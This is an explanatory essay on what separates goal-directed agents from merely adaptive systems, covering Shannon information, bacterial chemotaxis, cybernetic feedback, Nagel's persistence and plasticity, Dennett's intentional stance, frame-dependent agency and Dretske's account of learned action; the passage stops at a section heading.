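# How Goal-Directed Agents Differ from Adaptive Learning Systems in Responding to Information

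## What does it mean for a system to respond to information?

A goal-directed agent behaves as it does because that behaviour tends to bring about some outcome, as when a dog digs to get at a bone. An adaptive system changes its outputs, or how it produces them, in response to its inputs so that it does better by some standard. Many adaptive systems are not obviously goal-directed. A spam filter, for example, improves as its users mark messages as junk, but hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Philosophers of action and mind, psychologists who study animal learning, and computer scientists who build learning machines disagree about what an agent has that a merely adaptive system lacks, and some doubt that there is a single clear answer.

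Agents and adaptive systems both respond to information. This is different from carrying information, since something can carry a great deal of it without responding to any.

### Carrying information

A state carries information about a condition when the two are correlated, whether or not anything uses the correlation. *Biological Information* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the stock example of smoke and fire. Someone who sees smoke above the trees can predict a fire below, and someone who sees a forest burning at night can predict smoky air. The correlation need not be perfect, and the better a signal predicts its source, the more information it carries about it.

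Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the information in a signal as the uncertainty before it arrives minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers.

Take a town where it rains on half of all days, and a barometer whose needle points to "rain" or "dry" for the following day and is right nine times in ten, for wet days and dry days alike. Before anyone looks at the needle, the uncertainty is 1 bit. After a look, what remains is

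−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the needle carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. That is a good deal less than "90% right" suggests. Shannon worked through the reason with a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. The tempting answer is that 990 bits a second get through. The correct figure is 919, because the person at the far end does not know which digits are the wrong ones. The tempting way of counting also gives an absurd result for a line so noisy that its output has nothing to do with its input. Half the digits would still come out right by luck, and the line would get credit for 500 bits a second when a coin flipped at the receiving end would do equally well. Shannon's formula gives that line zero.

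Accuracy alone therefore does not determine how much information the needle carries. In a desert town where it rains one day in ten, a needle stuck at "dry" is right 90% of the time but carries no information, because looking at it doesn't change anyone's expectations. In the rainier town, a needle that is wrong nine times in ten carries the same 0.53 bits as the good one, because anyone who knows about the fault can read it backwards.

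This is a very thin notion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024), a newer entry with the same title, explains. Correlation runs both ways, so the rain carries as much information about the needle as the needle does about the rain. Correlations are also almost everywhere in the physical world. And there is no clear sense in which a correlation could be false, whereas a vervet monkey's snake call is false if there is no snake. Many philosophers and biologists want a richer notion of information for cases like the monkey's call, and have made several rival proposals.

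To respond to information, a system has to change what it does because of a state that carries the information. Carrying information in the thin sense is not enough, as tree rings show. The number and width of the rings correlate with the tree's age and the weather it has lived through, and researchers use them to reconstruct past climates. But the tree itself does not use this information, for example to time its flowering or control its growth.

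### Five systems that respond

Five examples recur in discussions of agency, or stand in well for the ones that do.

A thermostat contains a part whose state varies with the temperature of the room. When that state corresponds to a temperature below the setting, the thermostat switches the heating on, and it switches it off when the room has warmed up.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* alternates between runs, in which it swims roughly straight, and tumbles, which turn it in a random direction. To move up a gradient of an attractive chemical, the cell needs the current rate of change in concentration, as *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) sets out. The level of the chemical matters less. If the concentration is rising, the cell tends to run for longer before its next tumble, and over many runs it drifts towards higher concentrations.

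In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how much information the bacteria use to climb a gradient of attractant. They held cells still, raised and lowered the attractant around them in steps of 10%, and recorded the activity of an enzyme that relays the signal from the cell's receptors towards its motors. Separately, they tracked swimming cells to measure the concentration changes each cell encounters and how fast it climbs. In shallow gradients, the cells acquire on the order of a hundredth of a bit per second. A cell would need about one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second, to know before every tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. The cells still climb at about 66% of the highest speed possible with the information they acquire.

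The same experiment shows, as the tree example did, that even a strong correlation between a system and its surroundings is not necessarily a response. In a steady gradient, every change in concentration that a cell meets comes from its own swimming, so its behaviour correlates with those changes even if it is completely insensitive to the chemical. That cell would score as well informed on a plain measure of correlation. Mattingly and colleagues therefore split the measure into two directed flows, one from behaviour to signal and one from signal to behaviour, and counted only the second. A cell can climb the gradient only if that second flow is above zero.

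An *image classifier* takes the pixels of a picture as input and outputs labels. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories, including panda. Training also changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output for each picture.

A hungry rat sits in a chamber with a lever that sometimes delivers food. It sees the lever, notices when food arrives, and changes how often it presses. Psychologists have used this setup for decades, partly to find out whether a rat presses the lever out of habit or to get the food.

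A *language-model agent* is a language model (a program trained on a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives) running in a loop. It gets a task in words, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, receives the result as more text, and continues from there. Dung writes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that language models only put out text and cannot intervene in the world themselves, "at least when not augmented in some way". The loop and its tools are such an augmentation, because they let the model's outputs change files and accounts and return those changes to the model as new inputs.

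### Three ways of adjusting

All five systems adjust to their surroundings, but "adjust" covers three different processes. The machine learning term *policy* helps distinguish them. A policy is the rule, fixed or learned, that determines what a system does based on what it observes.

Reacting to an input is the quickest process, and it changes the output but not the policy. A thermostat does different things at 15 and 23 degrees while following the same rule. Reacting can involve a little memory. When Mattingly and colleagues suddenly raised the concentration around their immobile bacteria, the enzyme's response appeared within a fraction of a second and then faded over about ten seconds, so the cell in effect compares the present with the recent past. Biologists call this fading "adaptation". It prepares the cell for the next change without giving it a new rule for responding.

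Learning changes the policy itself, based on information the individual system has taken in. A rat that has received food from a lever behaves differently towards that lever afterwards. AlexNet learns in this sense during training. Once engineers stop adjusting its weights and deploy it, it only reacts to its inputs.

Finally, selection and design put a policy in place from outside the system. An engineer chose the temperature at which the thermostat switches. Evolution did something comparable for the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. The plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and triggers the change, but no individual gilia learned the connection. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, takes this example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who thought it very important whether a system had learned its response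 or had it built in. Software can also undergo selection. Sutton and Barto, in the *Introduction* to their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, describe "evolutionary methods" that run many fixed policies, keep the most successful, add random variations of them, and repeat. The policies improve across generations, although none improves during its own run.

Real systems mix the three. One of the textbook's examples is a gazelle calf that struggles to its feet minutes after birth and is running at 20 miles per hour half an hour later. Evolution gave the calf its initial abilities, and practice improved them. Language-model agents are harder to classify. Most keep their weights fixed during a task, as a system that only reacts would, but their input includes the record of the task so far, and they will often try a different command after one fails. Researchers describe this both as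 a fixed policy with a very long input and as learning within the task.

### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

Two kinds of training matter for the comparison with agents. In *supervised learning*, each input comes with the correct output. AlexNet receives a picture and produces a probability for each possible label. The training program compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts every weight slightly to make that label more probable. After training on many pictures, the network also labels new ones well, which is the purpose of the training.

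In *reinforcement learning*, the system is given a *reward*, a single number after each output, instead of the correct output. It has to find out by trial which outputs earn the most reward over time. Suppose AlexNet were trained this way and received a zero for labeling a panda "bear". The zero would not indicate which of the other 999 labels would have earned more. Unlike in pure supervised learning, the system therefore has to balance trying new outputs, which might earn more, against repeating those that have already worked.

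The other difference is where the inputs come from. AlexNet's label for one training picture has no effect on which picture comes next, whereas in reinforcement learning the system's output helps determine its next input. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that reached human-level play on Atari video games. Its inputs are the pixels on the screen, its outputs are the moves open to a human player, and its reward is the game score. A move that leaves the score unchanged may still be the only way to reach a part of the game where high scores are possible. DQN can learn to make such a move because its learning rule credits a later reward to the moves that led up to it.

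"Reward" here is a technical term for a number for the system to maximise. Sutton and Barto compare it with pleasure and pain, but only as an analogy. The rat's food is also a reward in the everyday sense. Language models commonly go through both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next piece of existing text, where the text itself supplies the right answer. Later they receive rewards, for example when they write code that passes its tests.

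### Two questions and six candidates

The difference between these systems may be one of kind or of degree. Minds may respond to information in a way that thermostats and classifiers do not share at all, or they may do more of the same thing, with more memory and flexibility. Views on agency differ in the same way. Butlin holds that systems produced by reinforcement learning are agents in a minimal sense and that systems produced by supervised learning are not. Dung prefers five scales (goal-directedness, autonomy, effect on the world, planning, and acting for reasons), so one system can rank above another on planning and below it on autonomy, with no answer to which is more of an agent overall.

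The other question is whether software comes to resemble a motivated agent as engineers make it respond to more information, over longer periods and in more varied ways. A motivated agent has lasting wants of its own that start, sustain and rank its activities. Responsiveness might instead grow without limit and never produce such wants.

What it means for a system to respond to information depends on which of six main criteria one adopts. The simplest is feedback, in which the system's output changes the condition it senses and the system corrects itself accordingly, as a thermostat does. A stricter criterion is learned use of information, in which a state drives behaviour because the system has learned to rely on what that state correlates with. AlexNet seems to meet this criterion, but a thermostat does not. The third is sensitivity to consequences, which means selecting outputs for what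 they lead to, including what they make possible later. DQN does this and AlexNet does not. The fourth is a model of the world, an internal representation of what would follow from each available action. The fifth, favoured by some philosophers and biologists, is having something at stake. A bacterium that follows the wrong gradient may starve, but nothing comparable happens to a classifier that mislabels an image. The last is responsiveness to reasons, the capacity to treat a fact as counting for or against doing something and to change course on that account. Humans are the clear case, and the only others Dung suggests are "perhaps intelligent animals".

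## Is having a goal a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) treated feedback as the distinguishing feature of purpose. The essay grew out of wartime work in which Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer, tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). It helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

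Rosenblueth and colleagues sorted behaviour with four questions. Each question applies only to behaviour that got a yes to the one before.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy for what it does? | Active: a running cat | Passive: a thrown stone |
| Can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal? | Purposeful: a homing torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel |
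| Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way? | Feedback: a homing torpedo | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does the object aim at where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a stimulus |

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to reach. A homing torpedo has one, and it steers according to how far off target it still is. This is *negative feedback*, in which an error produces a correction that reduces it. A striking snake gets no such correction, because its strike is over before a signal could travel from its eyes to its muscles. Rosenblueth and colleagues still thought that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the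 goal at some time. A thermostat has a purpose by the feedback standard, but AlexNet has none once its training is over, because whether it labelled a picture correctly doesn't affect what it does next.

A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it forecasts only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a running animal requires a second-order prediction because the thrower must forecast the stone's path as well. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that humans may differ from other mammals partly in managing higher orders of prediction. They had so far found no difference in kind between organisms and machines.

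Rosenblueth and colleagues took some of their evidence from medicine. When a machine's feedback is poorly damped, each correction can overshoot by more than the last, so the machine swings more and more widely around its target. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, have a very similar problem when they lift a glass of water to their mouths. The hand swings further as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The researchers proposed that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

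"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" treats purpose both as a fact about a system and as a way of describing it. It defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and admits that this definition is vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless". But it also calls the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact" and some machines "intrinsically purposeful". It adds that each division in its classification of behaviour picks out one interesting feature arbitrarily, and that other classifications would do as well.

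### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers, notably Ernest Nagel, wanted a definition that didn't mention an interpreter. They settled on two properties, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines in purely causal terms. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise divert it from the outcome, at least within a certain range. A falcon is both, because it makes its way to its prey from anywhere in a field and adjusts its flight if the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way. Anyone can check this by moving the falcon or blocking its path, without first deciding what the falcon wants.

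Unfortunately a marble in a bowl passes too. Release it anywhere on the inside of the bowl and it ends up at the bottom. Flick it on the way down and it still ends up there. Near the bottom of a round bowl of radius *R*, a marble of mass *m* at a distance *x* from the lowest point feels a restoring force of about

F = −(mg/R) × x,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A heating and cooling unit that corrects in proportion to its error follows a rule of the same form,

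output = −k × (T − T\*),

where *T* is the room's temperature, *T*\* the setting and *k* a constant. In both cases the correction opposes the error and grows with it. Nothing in the form of the equations separates the device with a goal from the marble without one.

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by adding conditions, and Bedau gives counterexamples in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. One condition was that at least two independent variables govern the system, but a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature meets it. Requiring two independent restoring forces does not exclude pendulums either, because a magnet under a steel bob supplies the second force. Requiring the two forces to coordinate excludes too much. Mammals keep the water content of their blood near 90% because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. This is a standard example of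 a goal-directed process, yet the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood and do not coordinate with each other.

Nagel's last proposal was that in a goal-directed system, the balance between disturbance and correction has to come from how the system is put together, and not from the laws of nature alone. A steam engine with a governor to regulate its speed meets this condition, because the corrections stop if someone disconnects the governor. Bedau replies that a ball in a bowl meets it too, since the ball no longer rolls back to the bottom if someone shatters the bowl, yet the ball has no goal.

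Rosenblueth and colleagues could have excluded the marble at their first question, since it does not supply the energy for its own return. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird only controls energy that remains outside it. By that test, a falcon would have no purpose while soaring in search of prey.

Nagel denied that a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl has a goal, because nearly every process that settles down would then have one and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau concludes that adding complexity cannot give the marble a goal, and that the marble lacks one because nothing benefits from its return to the bottom. If an animal had a marble and bowl as its organ of balance, the same motion would be part of a goal-directed system. On his view, a system's dynamics alone do not determine whether it has a goal.

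### The empty mousehole

The definition lets in too much, as the marbles show, but it also leaves things out. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole is waiting to catch a mouse, but there is no mouse to provide signals that correct the cat's behaviour, or for the cat to reach a "definite relation" to. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this objection to the cybernetic account in 1959. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the similar case of a salmon that swims home to a stream that has dried up.

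If the definition no longer requires the system to reach its goal, it is hard to say which goal the cat has. Its crouching is consistent with waiting for a mouse, but also with waiting for a bird. What a system achieves does not always show its goal either. Tugby recalls an example of a bird of prey that tries to kill its victims but systematically misses its aim and wounds them, so its record perfectly fits the goal of wounding.

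Tugby shows that a cat's goal can't be defined as whatever the cat would chase and catch if it appeared. Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would produce some salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The cat is waiting for a mouse even though it would not catch one. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it is not waiting for cream. Adding "unless something interferes" to the definition does not help much. A full list of possible interferences would never end, and without a list the definition only says that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

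Philosophers have had the same trouble defining fragility. "It would break if struck" fails as a definition because it can be true of things that aren't fragile. Imagine a sturdy foam dish that makes a noise when struck, and a listener who hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile. Hardly anyone concludes from this that fragility is unreal, so Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may also be a real property that no description of behaviour, actual or possible, fully captures. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the failed definitions that there are no goals, but it does not help to determine which goal a system has, such as whether a cat is waiting for a mouse or a bird.

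Experiments can often distinguish between goals that fit the same behavior. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Light and oxygen vary together, so the movements fit both the goal of steady light and the goal of steady oxygen. Artificial lamps separate the two, and the plankton follow the light. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, illustrate a limit of this method with a mouse in a maze. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not still come if it could only eat the cheese later. Further experiments could test these possibilities, but one can always specify the goal more finely than the experiments so far have tested.

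Okasha prefers to defend goals as facts by looking inside the system. On this account, a process has a goal if an inner state represents the end point and helps to produce the process. This explains how a cat at an empty mousehole can have the goal of catching a mouse, because the cat can represent a mouse that isn't there. It is harder to show that all the supposed cases of goal-directedness work this way. A tadpole's growth into a frog is a standard example, but whether anything in a tadpole represents a frog is controversial. Okasha thinks that if these processes share no such mechanism, people have grouped them together because they all look to humans like the pursuit of a goal.

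### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached goals through three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. For example, a thermostat's metal strip bends as it cools and will close a circuit. The *design stance* assumes that the thing works as designed, so a thermostat set to 19 degrees will turn on the heating in a room at 15. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In these terms, the thermostat will turn on the heating because it wants the room at 19 degrees, believes that the room is colder, and thinks that the heating will warm it.

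The intentional stance adds nothing to the design stance for an ordinary thermostat. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed that it does add something when it unifies behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. The only thing that unifies them is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. A thermostat doesn't meet Bennett's condition because one simple mechanism explains all its switching.

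Dennett himself saw no sharp line here. In *True Believers*, he imagines improving a thermostat bit by bit. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that its surroundings are probably cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. The original device could equally control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to one. The improved version has so many connections to heat and to its room that hardly any other interpretation fits.

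In the same essay, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. On the realist view, whether someone has a belief is like whether they have a virus, an internal matter that observers can only guess at. On the other view, it is like whether someone has style or talent. Dennett takes a position between the two, in which observers choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact.

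Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle. An Earthling overhears one side of a phone call, in which a woman learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and asks him to buy wine. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martians can predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation, and the Earthling's success looks like a miracle to them. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett explains that patterns in human affairs absorb physical variations "that might as well be considered random". The husband may take another road or buy the wine in another shop and still bring it home, which shows the plasticity and persistence described earlier and how a predictor can exploit them.

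Dennett, in *Real Patterns* (1991), defends such patterns as real by starting from centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point, and there may be no matter where it lies. Dennett compares it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Both are well defined, but only centres of gravity are useful in science, which Dennett takes as a reason to count them as real. His standard for patterns is similar. Data contain a pattern if a description of them can be shorter than a list of every item. Millhouse (2021), in *Really Real Patterns*, finds it unclear how much realism this amounts to, and proposes a stricter test, under which a system really has a pattern if a short program can faithfully translate the system's physical states into that pattern.

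Critics charge that Dennett makes goals depend on an observer. Bedau raises three objections to the view that human interest creates goals. The existence of goal-directed systems would depend on the existence of humans. Undiscovered forms of life would have no goals, because nobody takes an interest in them. And someone who cared a great deal about a marble could give it a goal by caring. These are good objections to that view, but they are much weaker against Dennett's. Someone could predict an undiscovered animal well by crediting it with wanting food, and caring about a marble does not make it easier to predict.

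### Four conditions and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency as a whole, not just having a goal, depends partly on the observer. They take four conditions for agency largely from biologically minded philosophers, and argue that applying each one requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. Together, the four choices form a *reference frame*, and the paper's main claim is that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to such a frame.

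An agent has to be distinct from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick. For some activities the stick is part of the person, who feels and acts through it, and for others it is a separate object. The boundary of a software agent is ambiguous in the same way. One can draw it around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the choice can change technical quantities such as the best available policy.

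To count as having a goal, a system has to be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball is moved from outside. One formal method looks for agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which, so its answer depends on which variables the model includes. For example, if someone left out the wrecking ball, the wall's fall would have no outside cause in the model.

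**Goal.** Here Abel and colleagues rely on a result from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the attempt to work out from a system's behaviour what reward it is maximising. Let the reward be zero for every action in every situation. Every policy then earns a total of

0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0,

so no policy earns more than any other and all of them are optimal. Whatever a system does, it is perfectly maximising this reward. Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse in a maze with no cheese is a concrete version, since every route is equally good for getting cheese that doesn't exist. It is also easy to invent a reward that favours exactly what a system does, by paying 1 for each action it in fact takes and 0 for any other. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees then has the goal of outputting 20 degrees. A rock, in one of Abel and colleagues' examples, has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a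 rock. To exclude such goals one needs some further principle, such as preferring simple rewards or asking whether the goal is useful for explanation.

Adaptivity requires a system's inputs to influence its outputs in the right way. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that "every system is adaptive with respect to" something, so one should ask what it is adaptive to. For example, a thermostat might follow a fixed table with two lines, "below 19 degrees, heating on" and "19 degrees or above, heating off". The thermostat adapts whenever the room crosses 19 degrees if any change of output in response to input counts as adaptation, but it never adapts if only a change in the table counts.

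The same redescription works on systems that learn. DQN's policy changes as it plays Atari games, which looks like a clear case of adaptation. One could also describe DQN with a table that lists its next move for every possible history of screens, moves and scores (and random numbers, if the program uses them), and learning would never change that table. Likewise, a language-model agent can correctly be described as learning within its task or as following a fixed policy. The two descriptions differ only in what they count as the input and what they count as the rule.

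### Relative to a frame, and still real

Whether something is an agent could depend on how we describe it and still be a matter of fact, just as velocity depends on a frame of reference. Suppose a passenger walks towards the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 30. Her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, because once we choose a frame, her motion determines her velocity in it. Other facts are the same in both frames, such as whether she reaches the front of the carriage before the train stops.

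Physicists have an exact rule for converting a velocity from one reference frame to another, but Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. They acknowledge that they also lack a mathematical definition of a reference frame and a formal proof that agency is frame-dependent.

Even if the verdict on whether a system is an agent depends on a choice of frame, different choices can give the same verdict. A person holding a stick is an agent whether or not the boundary includes the stick. Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that in some cases the choice of causal variables changes the verdict. Both claims allow for systems that are agents in every sensible frame and for others that are agents in none. Okasha makes a similar point about Dennett, that there can be clear cases of both real and "as if" goals even if no sharp line separates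 them.

The weakest step in Abel and colleagues' argument is calling the choice of frame "arbitrary". They also suggest that one could select frames by how well they predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett, and by that standard some frames would be better than others.

Suppose a mouse passes ten forks in a maze, each with two branches, and takes the branch towards the cheese every time. If its reward is zero everywhere, all routes are equally good, and the chance of this one is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the mouse is after the cheese and chooses correctly nine times in ten, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. By Shannon's measure, recording the route takes 10 bits under the first hypothesis and about 1.5 under the second. A goal of taking exactly these ten turns fits the route perfectly, but stating that goal takes 10 bits, one for each turn, so it saves nothing. Stating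 where the cheese is also takes some bits, but it predicts the mouse's route from other starting points too, which the list of turns does not. Formal measures of goal-directedness build on comparisons of this kind.

The marble does badly on this test because "it wants to be at the bottom" predicts only where it will come to rest, while elementary mechanics also predicts its path and timing. Someone who knew no mechanics would still predict better by treating the marble as if it wanted something, and Dennett's Martians could do without wants altogether. Predictive gain therefore depends on which alternatives are available, but once these are fixed, it doesn't depend on the observer.

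Evidence can also count against a way of describing a system. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders and make long detours to reach them, even when this means losing sight of the prey. Okasha reports experiments in which the spider turned out to follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, although it looks as if it surveys the ground and plans a route. If we describe the spider as a planner, we predict its behavior correctly in ordinary hunts but not when experimenters change the scene.

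Rajcic and Søgaard draw a stronger conclusion than this evidence supports. They hold that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right that such a measure does not find an explicit statement of the goal inside the system. But how well a model fits is a matter of fact, and two researchers who use the same model and data should get the same answer.

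Abel and colleagues show that "this system is an agent" is an incomplete claim until someone says where the system ends and what counts as a goal and as adaptation. Some disputes about software arise because people don't specify these things. AlexNet only reacts to pictures, for example, but if the system includes its training program, it corrects its own errors. People who disagree about whether a language model pursues goals may likewise have different systems in mind, either the model alone or the model with its loop and tools. They may also agree about the system but disagree about its goal, since a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behavior.

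## When does information guide behaviour rather than merely cause it?

Okasha suggests that a process has a goal if an inner state represents the end point and helps to produce the process. But what a state represents may have nothing to do with what it causes. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes an example from Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), in which a soprano's high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings may mean something, but the glass would break just the same if she were singing nonsense. If beliefs are states of the brain, their physical properties alone may move the muscles, and their meaning may contribute no more than the soprano's words do to breaking the glass.

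*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) retells Dretske's everyday example of his own walk to the kitchen. Dretske would say he went because he was thirsty and thought there was still a beer in the fridge. A biologist who knew enough could explain the same walk by nerve impulses and muscle contractions, without mentioning beer. Dretske wanted to keep both explanations and argued that they answer different questions.

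### Triggering and structuring causes

Suppose a friend's garage door opens when the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. Dretske calls the rise in temperature the *triggering cause*, the event that sets the process off. But this doesn't explain why the thermostat controls a garage door and not the heating. Perhaps the friend found that an open door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. Whatever led him to wire it this way is the *structuring cause*, which explains why this trigger has this effect. The garage door example comes from Lockery and Stich. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

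For Dretske, behaviour is the whole process in which an inner state causes a movement. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw down on a lever, the paw moves but the rat has not done anything. Because behaviour is a process, "Why did the rat press the lever?" can mean either "What set the process off?" or "Why does this inner state lead the rat to press the lever rather than do something else?" Neuroscience can answer the first question. The answer to the second is what Dretske calls a structuring cause, and he thought that we are always asking for one when we ask for someone's reasons. Suppose a duke stands up because the queen has come in. Her entrance causes his belief that she is entering, and his reasons explain why that belief makes him stand.

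### Three conditions for action

The meaning of a state can then help to explain behaviour if the state came to control a movement because of what it correlates with. In Butlin's formulation, Dretske requires three things before an output counts as an action:

1. The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
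3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Butlin illustrates the conditions with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. At first this state only carries information about the pellets and has no particular effect on what the bird does. As the bird explores, it pecks at some red pellets and finds them good to eat, and a connection gradually forms between the visual state and pecking. The bird now uses the state to find pellets, which for Dretske means that the state represents red pellets, or even that the bird thinks there are red pellets in front of it.

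The third condition excludes cases like the soprano's. Suppose the pellets are plastic, and an experimenter uses an electrode in the bird's brain to detect the visual state, giving the bird grain whenever it pecks while that state is active. The state still correlates with red pellets, and the bird still learns to peck when it is in that state. But it would have learned the same thing if the state had correlated with blue pellets or with nothing.

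Lockery and Stich describe how a correlation shapes learning in a rat. Pressing a lever brings food only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain correlates with the light from the start, but it does not yet make the rat press. Suppose the light is on for 20 of the rat's first 40 presses. Only those 20 bring food, so the light state is active at every rewarded press and at no unrewarded one. A state that correlates with the hum of a fan, which runs half the time regardless of the light, would be active at about ten rewarded presses and ten unrewarded ones. The light state therefore comes to control pressing, while the fan state does not. Comparing this account with the neuroscience of 1989, Lockery and Stich found good evidence for inner states that correlate with stimuli, and for brain regions that produce particular movements when stimulated, but neuroscientists could say very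 little about how learning by reward connects the two.

The trained rat will not press unless it is hungry, so Dretske's account needs desires as well as beliefs. According to *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993), Dretske identifies a basic desire for food with the tendency to form such connections when a movement brings food.

Learning also makes mistakes possible. Once the bird's visual state has the function of indicating red pellets, it can fail to perform that function, whereas a mere correlation cannot be false. If a red bead triggers that state and the bird pecks at the bead, the bird has made an error.

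### Does the meaning come too late?

Ludwig argues that Dretske has the order of events wrong. On Dretske's account, a state acquires its meaning when it comes to control a movement because of what it indicates. By then it already causes the movement, so its meaning cannot explain why it does. The explanation is the correlation between the state and what it indicates, which existed before the state meant anything. A defender could reply that the meaning at least points to this correlation, but Ludwig asks why we should not just mention the correlation instead.

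This is a strong objection to Dretske's claim that meaning itself explains behaviour, but a weaker one to his conditions for action, which require only the correlation and the learning. The bird still differs from the soprano's glass, because it would not have learned to peck at red pellets if its visual state had not correlated with them.

*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports another common complaint, that Dretske explains why states of a certain type cause movements of a certain type, but not how meaning contributes to a single act, such as one particular peck.

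Ludwig also objects that beliefs are too flexible for this account. Someone who believes that a colleague has insulted him may do nothing, return the insult, hit the colleague or plot his downfall, depending on what else he believes and wants. Explaining how a state came to cause one kind of movement leaves out most of what such a belief can do. Dretske could reply that learning gives the state a more general role, in which its effects depend on the person's other states, but Ludwig doubts that simple reward could train a state for such a role. Later networks like DQN make this doubt less convincing, because training by reward adjusts many of their internal states together, and each state's effect on the next move depends on the others. Such interdependence still falls far short of believing that one has been insulted. Lockery and Stich likewise think that Dretske's notion of representation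 is useful in animal psychology but a poor model of human thought.

### Why the thermostat and the scarlet gilia do not act

A thermostat comes close to meeting the conditions. Its metal strip bends with the temperature, and the engineer connected it to the heating for that reason, so the correlation helps explain why the device works as it does. But it does so only through the engineer, whose own beliefs and goals remain unexplained, and the thermostat itself has learned nothing. Dretske writes in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007), that in an agent "the thinking must explain the doing", but any thinking behind the thermostat's design was the engineer's.

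The scarlet gilia's flowers change colour in midsummer, and botanists say the plant does this "in order to" attract pollinators. Dretske rejects this description because the plant would change colour whether or not doing so attracted any. By contrast, when a bird learns to eat red pellets, its pecking depends on how its own earlier pecks turned out. If the pellets had been bitter, it would not have learned to eat them. Bauer notes that Dretske is less strict elsewhere, and accepts natural purposes when he discusses what gives a state the function of representing something.

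The gilia's evolutionary history complicates the contrast. If plants that changed colour at the right time left more offspring, then past success helps to explain why today's gilias change colour. The plants that succeeded were their ancestors, but it is not obvious why that should matter.

### Could evolution or design replace learning?

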